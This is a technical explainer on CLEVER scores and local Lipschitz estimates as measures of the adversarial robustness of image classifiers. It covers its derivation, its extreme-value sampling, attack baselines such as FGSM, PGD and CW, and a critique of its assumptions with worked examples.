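# CLEVER scores and Lipschitz estimates as measures of adversarial robustness

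## How does a Lipschitz constant say how far an input is from being misclassified?

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) is a score that estimates how much a given input, such as an image, would have to change before a neural network could classify it differently. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* as an alternative to the usual way of measuring robustness, which is to attack the network and record how well the attack works. They objected that the result depends on the attack as well as the network, since a network trained to resist one attack can still be fooled by another. CLEVER uses no attack. It divides the predicted class's lead over a rival class by an estimate of the lead's Lipschitz constant, which is how fast the lead can shrink near the input. The calculus that converts a Lipschitz constant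 into a distance is short and doesn't depend on how the constant was obtained.

### The distance in question

An image classifier takes a list of pixel intensities, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 784 intensities, and one from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, has 3,072. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. In what follows, f_j(x) is the logit of class j at input x, x0 is the input under study, and c is the class the network predicts for x0.

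In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues noticed that slightly altering an image, often too slightly to see, can change a network's prediction. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a well-known network misclassify images from ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

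The literature mostly measures the size of an alteration δ with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Turning one pixel of a greyscale image from black to white has size 1 in both. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 has size 0.1 in ℓ∞ but 2.8 in ℓ2, so a radius in one norm can't be compared directly with a radius in the other. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither norm perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person, and they use both because earlier work did.

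The minimum adversarial perturbation at x0 is the smallest ‖δ‖ for which some other class draws level with c or overtakes it:

smallest ‖δ‖ such that f_j(x0 + δ) ≥ f_c(x0 + δ) for some j ≠ c

Usually x0 + δ must also be a valid image, with every pixel between 0 and 1. The distance is targeted if the rival class j is fixed beforehand and untargeted if any rival is allowed, and the untargeted distance is the smallest of the targeted ones. The definition measures the distance to a change in the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. For an image the network already gets wrong, the distance to misclassification is zero, and Weng and colleagues leave such images out.

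The size of the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an input is generally intractable to compute, because it is a minimum over a non-convex set. Exact methods exist for small networks, but *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that checking a single input on a network of a few hundred neurons can take a few hours.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

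A successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimum adversarial perturbation. It produces an altered input that anyone can feed to the network to confirm that the prediction changes, so the minimum cannot be larger than the change the attack made, though it could be much smaller. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no change within some radius, called the certified radius, alters the prediction. Carlini and Wagner regard proof as the sound approach but a much harder one to carry out. They also note that an attack that often fails yields an upper bound of little use.

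Carlini and Wagner's case study was defensive distillation, a defence that retrains a network on the softened output probabilities of an earlier copy. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's new attacks succeeded on every image they tried against the distilled networks, which showed that those earlier attacks had missed existing adversarial examples.

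CLEVER estimates a lower bound on the distance to misclassification but, unlike a certificate or an attack, doesn't prove any bound. Suppose that for some image a certificate gives 0.4 and the best attack found a change of size 1.5. The true distance lies between the two. A CLEVER score of 0.9 is consistent with these results but doesn't narrow the range, since the true distance might be 0.6. A score of 2.0 would be wrong, because the attack found a smaller change that works. An attack can therefore show that a score is too high, but confirming that a score is a valid lower bound requires either the exact distance or a certificate at least as large as the score.

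### The attacks

Most of the attacks in this literature are white-box attacks, which assume that the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by the same amount ε, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's gradient. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They hypothesized that neural networks are close enough to linear that an attack that is easy to compute for a linear model should also work on them. One network they tried misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that using the sign makes the perturbation as large as an ℓ∞ limit allows. FGSM is designed to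 be fast and doesn't search for the smallest change that would cause a misclassification.

Kurakin and colleagues' iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) takes several smaller steps of the same kind and clips the total change to ε. Because ε is fixed for each run, Weng and colleagues obtained a distance for each image by running I-FGSM with eight values of ε between 0.01 and 1.0 and keeping the smallest distortion.

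Projected gradient descent (PGD) also alternates a gradient step with a projection back onto the ball of permitted changes, and often starts from a random point in that ball. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, called it the most popular white-box attack and showed that its fixed step size and its usual loss function can both make it fail.

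The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack searches directly for a small change that gets the input misclassified. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times the amount by which the leading logit still exceeds the target class's logit. It finds a good constant by binary search.

AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, the white-box FAB attack, and the black-box Square Attack. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from published defence papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models. AutoAttack has since become the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that listed more than 120 defended models at the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed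 Attack Ensembles* (2022).

Papers report the outcome of an attack in three ways, and the differences matter for any comparison with CLEVER. Attack distortion is the size of the change the attack found for an image, usually averaged over images. The attack success rate is the share of images for which the attack found an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly when the attack may change each by up to a fixed budget ε.

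An attack's average distortion means little without its success rate. When Carlini and Wagner compared objective functions for their attack on MNIST, using the hardest target class for each image, one function had a mean ℓ2 distortion of 2.93 with an 18% success rate, and another had a mean of 6.03 with a 100% success rate. The means cover only successful attacks, so the lower one reflects easier images rather than a stronger attack. Weng and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning their attacks until the success rate was 100% on every network.

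Robust accuracy and average distance can also rank networks differently, even with perfect attacks. Suppose networks A and B both classify every unaltered image correctly. On network A, every image is at distance 1 from a change of class. On network B, half the images are at 0.2 and half at 3. Network B has the larger average distance, 1.6 against 1, but for perturbations up to ε = 0.5 its robust accuracy is 50%, while network A's is 100%. This happens because very robust images offset fragile ones in the average, whereas robust accuracy depends only on whether each image's distance is above or below ε. A CLEVER score is a distance for one image, so very robust images can also offset fragile ones in a mean of CLEVER scores.

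### From steepness to a radius

A function h has Lipschitz constant L on a region if L is the smallest number for which

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of points x and y in the region. It is the steepest average slope between any two points. When the region is all possible inputs the constant is global, and when it is a ball around one input the constant is local. For a differentiable function on a convex region, L equals the largest gradient norm found there, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, set out for the ℓ2 case.

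Their survey gives a small example of how such constants can be overestimated. The sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, but earlier literature had listed it as 1. The value 1 is a valid upper bound on the slope, but it is four times larger than necessary, so dividing by it gives a distance four times too short.

Now take a rival class j and define the margin g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x). At x0 the margin is positive, and the prediction can pass to class j only where g has fallen to zero. How far must one travel for that? In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues begin with the mean value theorem. For any change δ there is some point on the straight line from x0 to x0 + δ, at a fraction s of the way along, where

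g(x0 + δ) = g(x0) + ∇g(x0 + sδ) · δ

The dot product on the right is the change in the margin. Hölder's inequality limits its size:

|∇g · δ| ≤ ‖∇g‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norms p and q are dual to one another. If changes to the input are measured in ℓ2, then q = 2 and the gradient's size is its Euclidean length. If they are measured in ℓ∞, then q = 1 and the gradient's size is the sum of the absolute values of its components, because a change that may shift every pixel by a full unit lets each component contribute its full absolute value.

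Nobody knows beforehand where on the line the special point lies. But if ‖δ‖ is at most some radius R, the point lies inside the ball of radius R around x0, and the gradient norm there cannot exceed the largest gradient norm in the ball, which is the local Lipschitz constant L of g. Therefore, for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R,

g(x0 + δ) ≥ g(x0) − L ‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays above zero as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x0)/L. Since the argument covered only changes inside the ball, the radius it delivers is

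radius = min( g(x0)/L, R )

One repeats the calculation for every rival class, using that class's margin and L, and takes the smallest result. The rival class with the highest score may not give the smallest result, because the margin over a lower-scoring class may have a larger L.

In one dimension, the graph of g must stay within the cone formed by the two lines through (x0, g(x0)) with slopes L and −L. The radius is the distance from x0 to the point where the falling line reaches zero.

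Neither a large margin nor a small Lipschitz constant is a sign of robustness on its own. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 10 makes every margin and every Lipschitz constant ten times larger, but it does not change the network's decisions or the ratio of margin to Lipschitz constant.

The direction of an error in L also matters. A proved upper bound on L may give a radius that is too small, but that radius is still certified. If the value used is below the true L, the radius may be too large and is no longer certified. Searching or sampling for steep points can miss the steepest one, so any error in the raw maximum is an underestimate of L, which can make the radius too large.

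### Local, global and cross-Lipschitz constants

This local form of the guarantee comes from *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017). Earlier work had suggested using the global Lipschitz constant of each logit separately. Hein and Andriushchenko instead used the local Lipschitz constant of the difference between two logits.

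They used the Lipschitz constant of the difference f_c − f_j, which they named the cross-Lipschitz constant, instead of the separate constants of f_c and f_j. The sum of the two separate constants is a valid upper bound on the constant of the difference, but it can be far too large. For example, let f_c = 50a + b and f_j = 50a − b for an input with two coordinates a and b. Each logit has an ℓ2 constant of just over 50, so the sum is about 100, but the margin f_c − f_j is 2b, which has a constant of 2. The term 50a changes both logits equally and has no effect on the decision, yet it would make a radius computed from the sum about fifty times too small.

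They also restricted the constant to a ball around the input, reasoning that a good classifier should be nearly flat over large regions and change sharply between them. The sharp changes make a global constant large even for an input in the middle of a flat region, where a local constant can be small.

To see how much this matters, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and calculated the ℓ2 guarantee with both the global and the local Lipschitz constant. The figures below are the global guarantee divided by the local one, averaged over test images, so 0.13 means the global guarantee was on average 13% of the local one. Dropout switches off random units during training, weight decay penalises large weights, and cross-Lipschitz regularisation penalises margins that change steeply at the training points.

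| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Cross-Lipschitz regularisation | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The local guarantee was better for every network and dataset, by a factor of up to about eight. Locality may not explain all of that difference, because Hein and Andriushchenko could not compute either constant exactly. They used proven upper bounds on both, and the global bound is a simple product of the sizes of the two layers' weights, which can exceed the true global constant. Still, they tested these guarantees on shallow networks, and they expected global constants to be too coarse to be useful for deep ones.

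They also ran a search for adversarial examples on the same networks, which puts an upper bound next to each lower bound, and described the two as "not too far away". For one image of a handwritten 1 the search needed an ℓ2 change of 1.1 on the dropout network and 1.2 on the weight-decay network, and both altered images still plainly showed a 1. On the network with cross-Lipschitz regularisation it needed 2.6, and by then the picture really did lie somewhere between a 1 and an 8. (At that size the change of class is hardly a mistake any more.)

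Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem requires logits with continuous derivatives, and their method of evaluating it for neural networks was practical only with a single hidden layer. Most networks don't meet the derivative requirement because they use ReLU units, which output max(0, u) and so have a corner at u = 0, where no gradient exists. Hein and Andriushchenko used a smooth substitute for ReLU. Weng and colleagues, in the paper that introduced CLEVER, extended the guarantee to ReLU networks by replacing the largest gradient norm with the largest one-sided slope in any direction, which exists even at a corner. Then they followed the straight line from one input to another. A ReLU network has only finitely many patterns of active and inactive units, so the line crosses finitely many corners. Between corners the function is smooth and the mean value theorem applies, so the changes over the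 pieces add up to at most L times the length of the line. The inequality therefore still holds, as does the radius derived from it. They had no way to compute L for a deep network, so CLEVER samples gradients instead.

### When the radius is exact

For a linear margin, the Lipschitz bound equals the true distance to misclassification. Suppose an input has coordinates a and b, and its margin is g = 3a + 4b. At a = 2, b = 1, the margin is 10. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so the local and global Lipschitz constants are equal and R can be arbitrarily large.

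In the ℓ2 norm the gradient has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the radius is 10/5 = 2. Moving a distance of 2 directly against the gradient leads to a = 0.8 and b = −0.6, where the margin is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. For the ℓ∞ norm, the dual norm of the gradient is 3 + 4 = 7, so the radius is 10/7, about 1.43. Subtracting 10/7 from both coordinates gives a = 4/7 and b = −3/7, where the margin is also zero. No smaller change brings the margin to zero in either norm, so both radii are exact. The ℓ∞ step moves each coordinate by the same amount against the sign of its gradient, as FGSM does, so on a linear margin FGSM with the right ε finds the minimum adversarial perturbation in that norm.

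Hein and Andriushchenko note that the radius is likewise exact for linear classifiers in general. The linear case also shows why images are fragile in the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose a linear margin on MNIST has a gradient of 1 for each of the 784 pixels, and the margin at some image is 28. The gradient's ℓ2 norm is √784 = 28, so the ℓ2 radius is 1. Its ℓ1 norm is 784, so the ℓ∞ radius is 28/784, or about 0.036. Shifting every pixel by less than 4% of the brightness range is enough to bring the margin to zero. Limits on pixel values rule out some changes, so they may raise the true distance a little, but they can never lower it below the radius.

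### Why an exact constant can still give a loose radius

Real margins bend, and then the radius can fall far short of the true distance even when L is exactly right. Consider an input with a single coordinate t and the margin

g(t) = 3 − t for t ≥ 0, and g(t) = 3 − 6t for t < 0

with x0 at t = 0. (A ReLU network can compute this function, as 3 − t + 5·max(0, −t).) The margin at x0 is 3. Going right, it falls with slope 1 and reaches zero at t = 3. Going left, it rises with slope 6 and never reaches zero at all. The minimum adversarial perturbation is 3. The Lipschitz constant is 6, because it takes the steepest slope without regard to direction, and the radius is 3/6 = 0.5. The guarantee is true, and it is six times too small. All of the steepness that L has picked up leads away from the boundary.

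A ball around an image leaves far more room for this, since it has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In Hein and Andriushchenko's proof, the denominator of the bound is at first the average gradient norm along the straight path that δ takes. The proof then loosens the bound by replacing this average with the largest gradient norm anywhere in the ball, including at points the path never visits. Hölder's inequality adds more slack whenever δ and the gradient do not line up. A better estimate of L would not remove either source of slack.

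The bound can be looser for one network than for another, so it can rank them in the wrong order even when both Lipschitz constants are exact. For example, a second network might have the margin 3 − 2t for all t. This margin reaches zero at t = 1.5 and has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so its radius is 1.5, equal to the true distance. The first network, with the margin above, has a radius of 0.5 and a true distance of 3. The second network therefore looks three times as robust as the first when it is actually half as robust.

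Using a smaller ball doesn't help in this example, because every ball around t = 0, however small, contains some of the steep side. It does help when the steep part is further away. If the corner moves to t = −1, the margin is 3 − t for all t ≥ −1 and has the steeper slope of 6 only for t < −1. The boundary is still at t = 3.

| R | L in the ball | g(x0)/L | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
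| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shrinking the ball's radius R from 2 to 1 leaves the steep region outside, so L drops to 1 and the quotient becomes 3, the true distance. But the proof now covers only changes of size up to 1, so the certified radius is 1. With R = 0.5, it is 0.5. The certified radius is the smaller of the quotient and R. Enlarging the ball can't lower L, so the quotient never rises as R grows, and the best R is where the two meet. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore take the maximum over all R, which they find by binary search. Weng and colleagues instead set R beforehand as an input to CLEVER. A score below R therefore depends on how steep the margin is throughout a ball of that preset radius, and a score equal to R means only that the estimated distance is at least R.

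## How does CLEVER estimate that distance from sampled gradients?

Computing the radius min(g(x0)/L, R) requires the margin g(x0) and the local Lipschitz constant L. Running the network once on the image gives the margin. L is the largest gradient norm in the ball of radius R around the image, and searching that ball exhaustively is impractical because it has one dimension for each intensity in the image, or 150,528 for the ImageNet photographs that Weng and colleagues used. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing a network's gradients, gives the gradient at any single point with little computation. But the largest norm found at many random points is usually smaller than L, by an amount that can't be determined from that value alone.

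CLEVER tries to correct for this shortfall with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in samples. It collects the largest gradient norm from each of many separate samples, fits a distribution to these maxima, and uses the upper end of that distribution as L. Wood and Zhang had already applied extreme value theory to Lipschitz constants in 1996, but they worked with functions of one variable and used slopes between pairs of points, whereas Weng and colleagues sample gradient norms directly.

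### The algorithm

The targeted version estimates the distance to one chosen rival class j. Its inputs are the network, the image x0, the class j, the norm p in which to measure changes, the sampling radius R, the number of batches Nb and the number of points in each batch Ns. The steps are:

1. Form the margin g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), and find the norm q that is dual to p.
2. Draw Ns points uniformly at random from the ball of radius R around x0.
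3. At each point, compute the gradient of g by backpropagation and take its q-norm.
4. Keep the largest of the Ns norms.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are Nb maxima, one for each batch.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed maxima most probable.
7. Take the upper end of the fitted distribution as the estimate of L.
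8. Return g(x0)/L or R, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the margin is 4, the batch maxima lie between 6.8 and 7.5, and the fitted distribution ends at 8. With R = 5, the score is 4/8 = 0.5. If the largest gradient norm in the ball is actually 16, the correct radius is 4/16 = 0.25, half the score. An attack might then change the prediction at a distance of 0.3, even though the score is 0.5.

The fit gives some protection against this error. The fitted distribution can't end below the largest observed maximum, because it would then give that observation a probability of zero. CLEVER's estimate of L is therefore at least as large as the raw sampled maximum, so its score is no higher than the one the raw maximum would give. But the estimate can still be below the true constant, as it is in the example.

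The untargeted version runs the targeted one for every rival class and keeps the smallest score. Each image has nine rival classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10, but 999 in ImageNet. In the instructions for the CLEVER code, Weng and colleagues warn that the untargeted score takes a lot of computation for datasets with many classes, and they suggest using the score for the second most probable class as a rough substitute. This score is always at least as high as the untargeted score.

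The same instructions include an example that uses 100 batches of 512 points to score an ImageNet photograph of a bustard on ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. The ℓ2 score is 0.132 for ptarmigan, another ground bird and the second most probable class. It is 0.612 for pay-phone, a class picked at random, and 0.644 for chickadee, the least probable class. By this estimate, the photograph is much nearer to being classified as a ptarmigan than as a pay-phone. According to the instructions, scores may vary slightly from run to run because the points are random.

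### Why a reverse Weibull distribution?

Let F(y) be the probability that the gradient norm at a random point in the ball is at most y. The largest of n independent norms is at most y only if all n are, which has probability F(y)^n. As n grows, this probability goes to zero for every y below the upper end of the norm's range, so the distribution of the maximum concentrates at that upper end. To see its shape, one has to shift and rescale the maximum as n grows.

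The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem describes the shapes that can result. Suppose there are numbers a_n > 0 and b_n for which

F(a_n y + b_n)^n → G(y) as n → ∞

and G is non-degenerate, meaning that it is not concentrated on a single value. Then G belongs to one of three families. A Gumbel distribution extends without limit in both directions. A Fréchet distribution has a lower end but no upper end. A reverse Weibull distribution has a finite upper end a, and its distribution function is

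G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a

where b > 0 sets the spread and c > 0 sets the shape. The theorem plays the same role for maxima that the central limit theorem plays for averages, and it applies to maxima from a wide range of distributions F.

Weng and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because its distributions have a finite upper endpoint. If the margin has a finite Lipschitz constant, no gradient norm in the ball can exceed it, so the distribution of the norms must also have a finite upper endpoint, which is the constant CLEVER estimates.

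The argument rules out the Fréchet family but, strictly, not the Gumbel family. Maxima of a bounded quantity can follow a Gumbel distribution in the limit if values close to the upper end are rare enough. An example is a quantity that exceeds y with probability exp(−1/(a − y)) near its upper end a. The paper that introduced CLEVER doesn't discuss this case, but it matters for the fit because a reverse Weibull distribution can imitate a Gumbel distribution very closely. If a = m + cs and b = cs for fixed m and s, then

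((a − y)/b)^c = (1 − (y − m)/(cs))^c → exp(−(y − m)/s) as c → ∞

which gives the Gumbel distribution function. Along this path the shape hardly changes once c is large, while the upper end a moves off to infinity. When batch maxima look like Gumbel values, then, the data do little to determine the one parameter that CLEVER needs.

Weng and Zhang (2017) note in *clever.py*, the script that does the fitting, that the optimiser sometimes diverges to very large values of a, b and c. By default, the script therefore adds a penalty of 0.01 × c² to the quantity it minimises. The penalty is 1 when c is 10 and 100 when c is 100, so it strongly discourages the Gumbel-like fits. A smaller c generally means a nearer upper end, a smaller L and a higher score, so the size of the penalty may affect the score for some images.

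The script also includes steps that the published algorithm lacks. The optimiser can settle on a bad fit if it starts too far from the right shape, so the script starts it from seven values of c between 0.1 and 100 and keeps the fit that does best on a statistical test. If even the best fit does very badly on that test, the script uses the largest sampled gradient norm as L instead. The script omits the cap at R, so a user who wants the published score has to apply the cap separately.

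### Settings, cost and the number of batches

Weng and colleagues used Nb = 500, Ns = 1,024 and R = 5 in all the experiments of the original paper. Each targeted score thus took 512,000 gradients. They timed one batch of 1,024 gradients for three ImageNet networks on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Multiplying their figures by the number of batches gives the time for one image and one target class:

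| Network | One batch | 50 batches | 500 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 s | 2.4 min | 24 min |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 s | 4.2 min | 42 min |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 s | 7.4 min | 74 min |

The CLEVER paper reports scores for 100 ImageNet images, each against three target classes. For Inception-v3 at the full settings, computing these scores would take about 15 days on one such card. An untargeted score for a single image needs 999 separate runs and would take over seven weeks.

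Using fewer batches would take much less computation, so Weng and colleagues compared scores from 50, 100, 250 and 500 batches. They considered 50 or 100 batches usually enough for a reasonably accurate estimate on the three ImageNet networks. The number of batches also made very little difference on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, except for an MNIST network with bounded ReLU, a defence that caps the output of each ReLU unit. More batches improved the estimate for that network. Its average targeted ℓ2 score was higher than the average distortion found by the CW attack, so some of its scores were certainly too high.

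Weng and colleagues recommend starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the score stops changing. This checks whether random variation between samples is still affecting the score. It will nearly always miss a steep region that uniform sampling almost never reaches, because the additional batches come from the same distribution.

### How well does the distribution fit?

To check the fit, Weng and colleagues applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the batch maxima for each image. The test measures the largest vertical gap between the distribution function of the data and the fitted one. It gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the data came from the fitted distribution. They accepted a fit if the p-value was above 0.05.

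For ten of the eleven networks Weng and colleagues tested, at least 98% of the fits passed for every type of target class and both norms. For the other, the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, the pass rate ranged from 93.3% to 98.2%. They took these results to validate the reverse Weibull distribution and concluded that its fitted endpoint is a good estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.

The pass rates are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the test is lenient here. The standard p-value assumes that the distribution was fixed before anyone saw the data, but its three parameters were estimated from the same maxima that the test compares it with. This pulls the curve towards the data and makes the gap smaller. If the published fits also came from the script's procedure of trying seven starting points and keeping the highest p-value, that would have raised the pass rate further.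 The results also point to leniency, because a properly calibrated test at the 0.05 level rejects about 5% of fits, or about 25 in every 500, even when the distribution is exactly right. On the MNIST network with a single hidden layer, this test rejected none for any target class under either norm.

A second weakness is that the test depends on the whole curve, while CLEVER uses only its upper endpoint, a. For example, the reverse Weibull distribution with a = 8, b = 1 and c = 10, which would produce maxima like those in the toy case above, is very close to the one with a = 12, b = 5 and c = 50. Their distribution functions differ by at most about 0.02. With 500 maxima, the usual Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects at the 0.05 level only if the gap exceeds about 0.06, so it would seldom distinguish them. Yet with a margin of 4, the first gives a score of 0.5 and the second a score of 0.33. Maximum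 likelihood uses the data more efficiently than the test and may often pick the better of the two, but passing the test doesn't show that it has done so.

The test also can't reveal a steep region that the samples missed. Suppose that gradients of norm 16 occur in one part in ten billion of the ball, and that everywhere else the norms follow a smooth distribution ending at 8. The chance that any of 512,000 points lands in the steep part is about 1 in 20,000. The batch maxima will almost certainly fit a distribution that ends at 8, so the fit will pass the test and the score will be twice the correct radius. The limit theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes what happens as batches grow without limit, and batches of 1,024 points are far too small for the steep part to affect their maxima.

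### Where the sampled points lie

How likely CLEVER is to miss a steep region depends on where the sampled points fall, which Weng and colleagues don't discuss. The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the share of the volume within 90% of the radius is 0.9^d. That share is 81% in two dimensions but about 10^−36 in the 784 dimensions of MNIST, so none of 512,000 uniformly drawn points can be expected to fall there. About half of the points lie in the outermost 0.1% of the radius. With R = 5, CLEVER in effect samples gradients at a distance of 5 from the image, and the concentration is even stronger in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

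An adversarial example is usually much closer than that. The untargeted CW attack on an ordinary seven-layer network changed MNIST images by about 1.5 on average in the ℓ2 norm, and CIFAR-10 images by about 0.2. Almost no samples therefore fall between the image and the decision boundary, where the slope determines the true distance.

The points also lie in unhelpful directions, because a random direction in 784 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, including the one to the nearest boundary. A point at distance 5 has typically moved only 5/√784, or about 0.18, toward that boundary. It is the original digit plus random noise of about 0.18 per pixel, and many of its pixels will be outside the valid range because the published algorithm doesn't restrict the points to valid images. An attack, by contrast, coordinates its pixel changes so that they all reduce the margin.

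This could mislead CLEVER on the image with a margin of 4. Suppose the gradient norm is 16 at every point within a distance of 2.5 from the image, and at most 8 further out. The true constant for R = 5 is 16, so the radius is 4/16 = 0.25. But the steep region fills only 0.5^784 of the ball's volume, about 10^−236, so every sampled norm will be at most 8. If the fitted end is also 8, the score is 4/8 = 0.5. The true distance is 0.25 if the margin falls in a straight line towards the boundary. With R = 1, all the sampled points would have been in the steep region, and CLEVER would have found the right constant.

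As this example shows, a larger R can lower the sampled estimate even though it can't lower the true local constant. This happens because nearly all of the points move outwards, leaving the inner region unsampled. Sampling at several radii and keeping the largest estimate would fix this problem, but could still miss steep regions that cover only a narrow range of directions.

The geometry shows only that the estimate of L describes a different region from the one that matters, so its accuracy depends on how the network behaves between the two. This doesn't imply that CLEVER scores are usually too high. Gradients may well be larger for noisy images than for clean ones, in which case sampling far from the original image would raise the estimate of L and lower the score.

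The stated settings imply that the ℓ∞ experiments also used R = 5, which would be an even stranger choice for that norm. A point drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball of radius 5 has each pixel shifted by 2.5 on average, two and a half times the full range from black to white, so almost nothing of the picture would remain. The released code may behave differently. It collects gradients once for each image and target, then computes the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ scores from the same file, so all three scores may use the same sample points.

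### Networks whose gradients take only finitely many values

Weng and colleagues' own analysis of a simple case creates a difficulty for the limit theorem. They consider a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of U ReLU units. Each unit switches on or off at a flat boundary, and the U boundaries cut the input space into at most

M = C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d)

regions, where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of U. Within a region the same units are active throughout, so the network is linear and the gradient is constant. A random point in the ball therefore has one of at most M gradient norms, and the probability of each is the share of the ball's volume that the corresponding regions occupy. (The statement of the theorem calls the distribution function piecewise linear, but the proof shows that it is a step function.)

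A step function of this kind has no reverse Weibull limit. The largest gradient norm, L, occurs with a fixed probability P > 0, so a batch of n points includes it with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n, which tends to 1 as n grows. In large enough batches, nearly every maximum is exactly L. Shifting and rescaling these maxima cannot produce a non-degenerate limiting distribution, so the condition of the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem fails. The same reasoning applies to deeper ReLU networks, including most of those in the experiments, because they also have finitely many patterns of active units and a constant gradient within each.

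In practice, the number of regions is so large that the problem may never show. With 784 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, M is about 10^308, and the gradient norms of 512,000 random points could look continuous. A reverse Weibull distribution may then fit the observed maxima well, as the tests suggest, but there is no longer a theoretical reason to believe that its upper end is the true constant. At the sample sizes in use, the fitted curve is an empirical description of the maxima from batches of 1,024 points, and using it to estimate the gradient norm in the steepest region of the ball is an extrapolation.

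### Second-order CLEVER

The first-order score uses only the largest gradient norm in the ball, so it treats the margin as if it might fall at its steepest rate from the very start. In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng and colleagues propose a score that starts from the actual slope at the image and estimates how quickly the slope can change. It requires a network that is twice differentiable, for example one with tanh or sigmoid units. For such a network there is a fraction s between 0 and 1 for which

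g(x0 + δ) = g(x0) + ∇g(x0) · δ + ½ δᵀ H(x0 + sδ) δ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the margin. Let γ = g(x0) be the margin, b the norm of the gradient at x0, and a the largest norm of the Hessian in the ball. (These letters have nothing to do with the parameters of the Weibull distribution.) Bounding the last two terms as in the first-order case gives

g(x0 + δ) ≥ γ − b‖δ‖ − ½ a‖δ‖²

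and solving for the distance at which the right-hand side reaches zero gives

radius = min( (−b + √(b² + 2aγ))/a, R )

Only one of the three quantities, a, needs sampling. Weng and colleagues consider only the ℓ2 norm, for which the norm of the Hessian is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. They compute this norm at each random point by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. Then they fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the batch maxima, as before.

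An example with a single input shows how the second-order formula can give a larger radius than the first-order one. Let the margin be g(t) = 4 − 2t − 2t², with x0 at t = 0. The margin reaches zero at t = 1, so the minimum adversarial perturbation is 1. Here γ = 4, b = 2 and a = 4, so the second-order radius is (−2 + √36)/4 = 1, which is exact. For R = 5, the steepest slope in the ball is 22, at t = 5, so the first-order radius is only 4/22, or about 0.18. The best choice of R would raise it only to about 0.78. The second-order formula does worse when the margin bends sharply in a small part of the ball, because this increases the value of a without necessarily making the gradient large anywhere.

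Weng and colleagues compared the two scores on CIFAR-10, using a seven-layer network with tanh units and a validation accuracy of 72.6%. They used 100 batches of 200 points for both scores, far fewer than in the original paper. The table gives the average ℓ2 scores, the average distortion found by the CW attack, and the share of images for which the second-order score was larger.

| Target class | First-order | Second-order | CW attack | Second-order larger |
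|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 0.310 | 46% |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.264 | 24% |
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.101 | 82% |

The second-order score had the higher average only for the runner-up class, which matters most for an untargeted attack. All the average scores were about four to seven times smaller than the attack's average distortion. Some of that gap may come from the attack, since its distortion is only an upper bound on the minimum distortion, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

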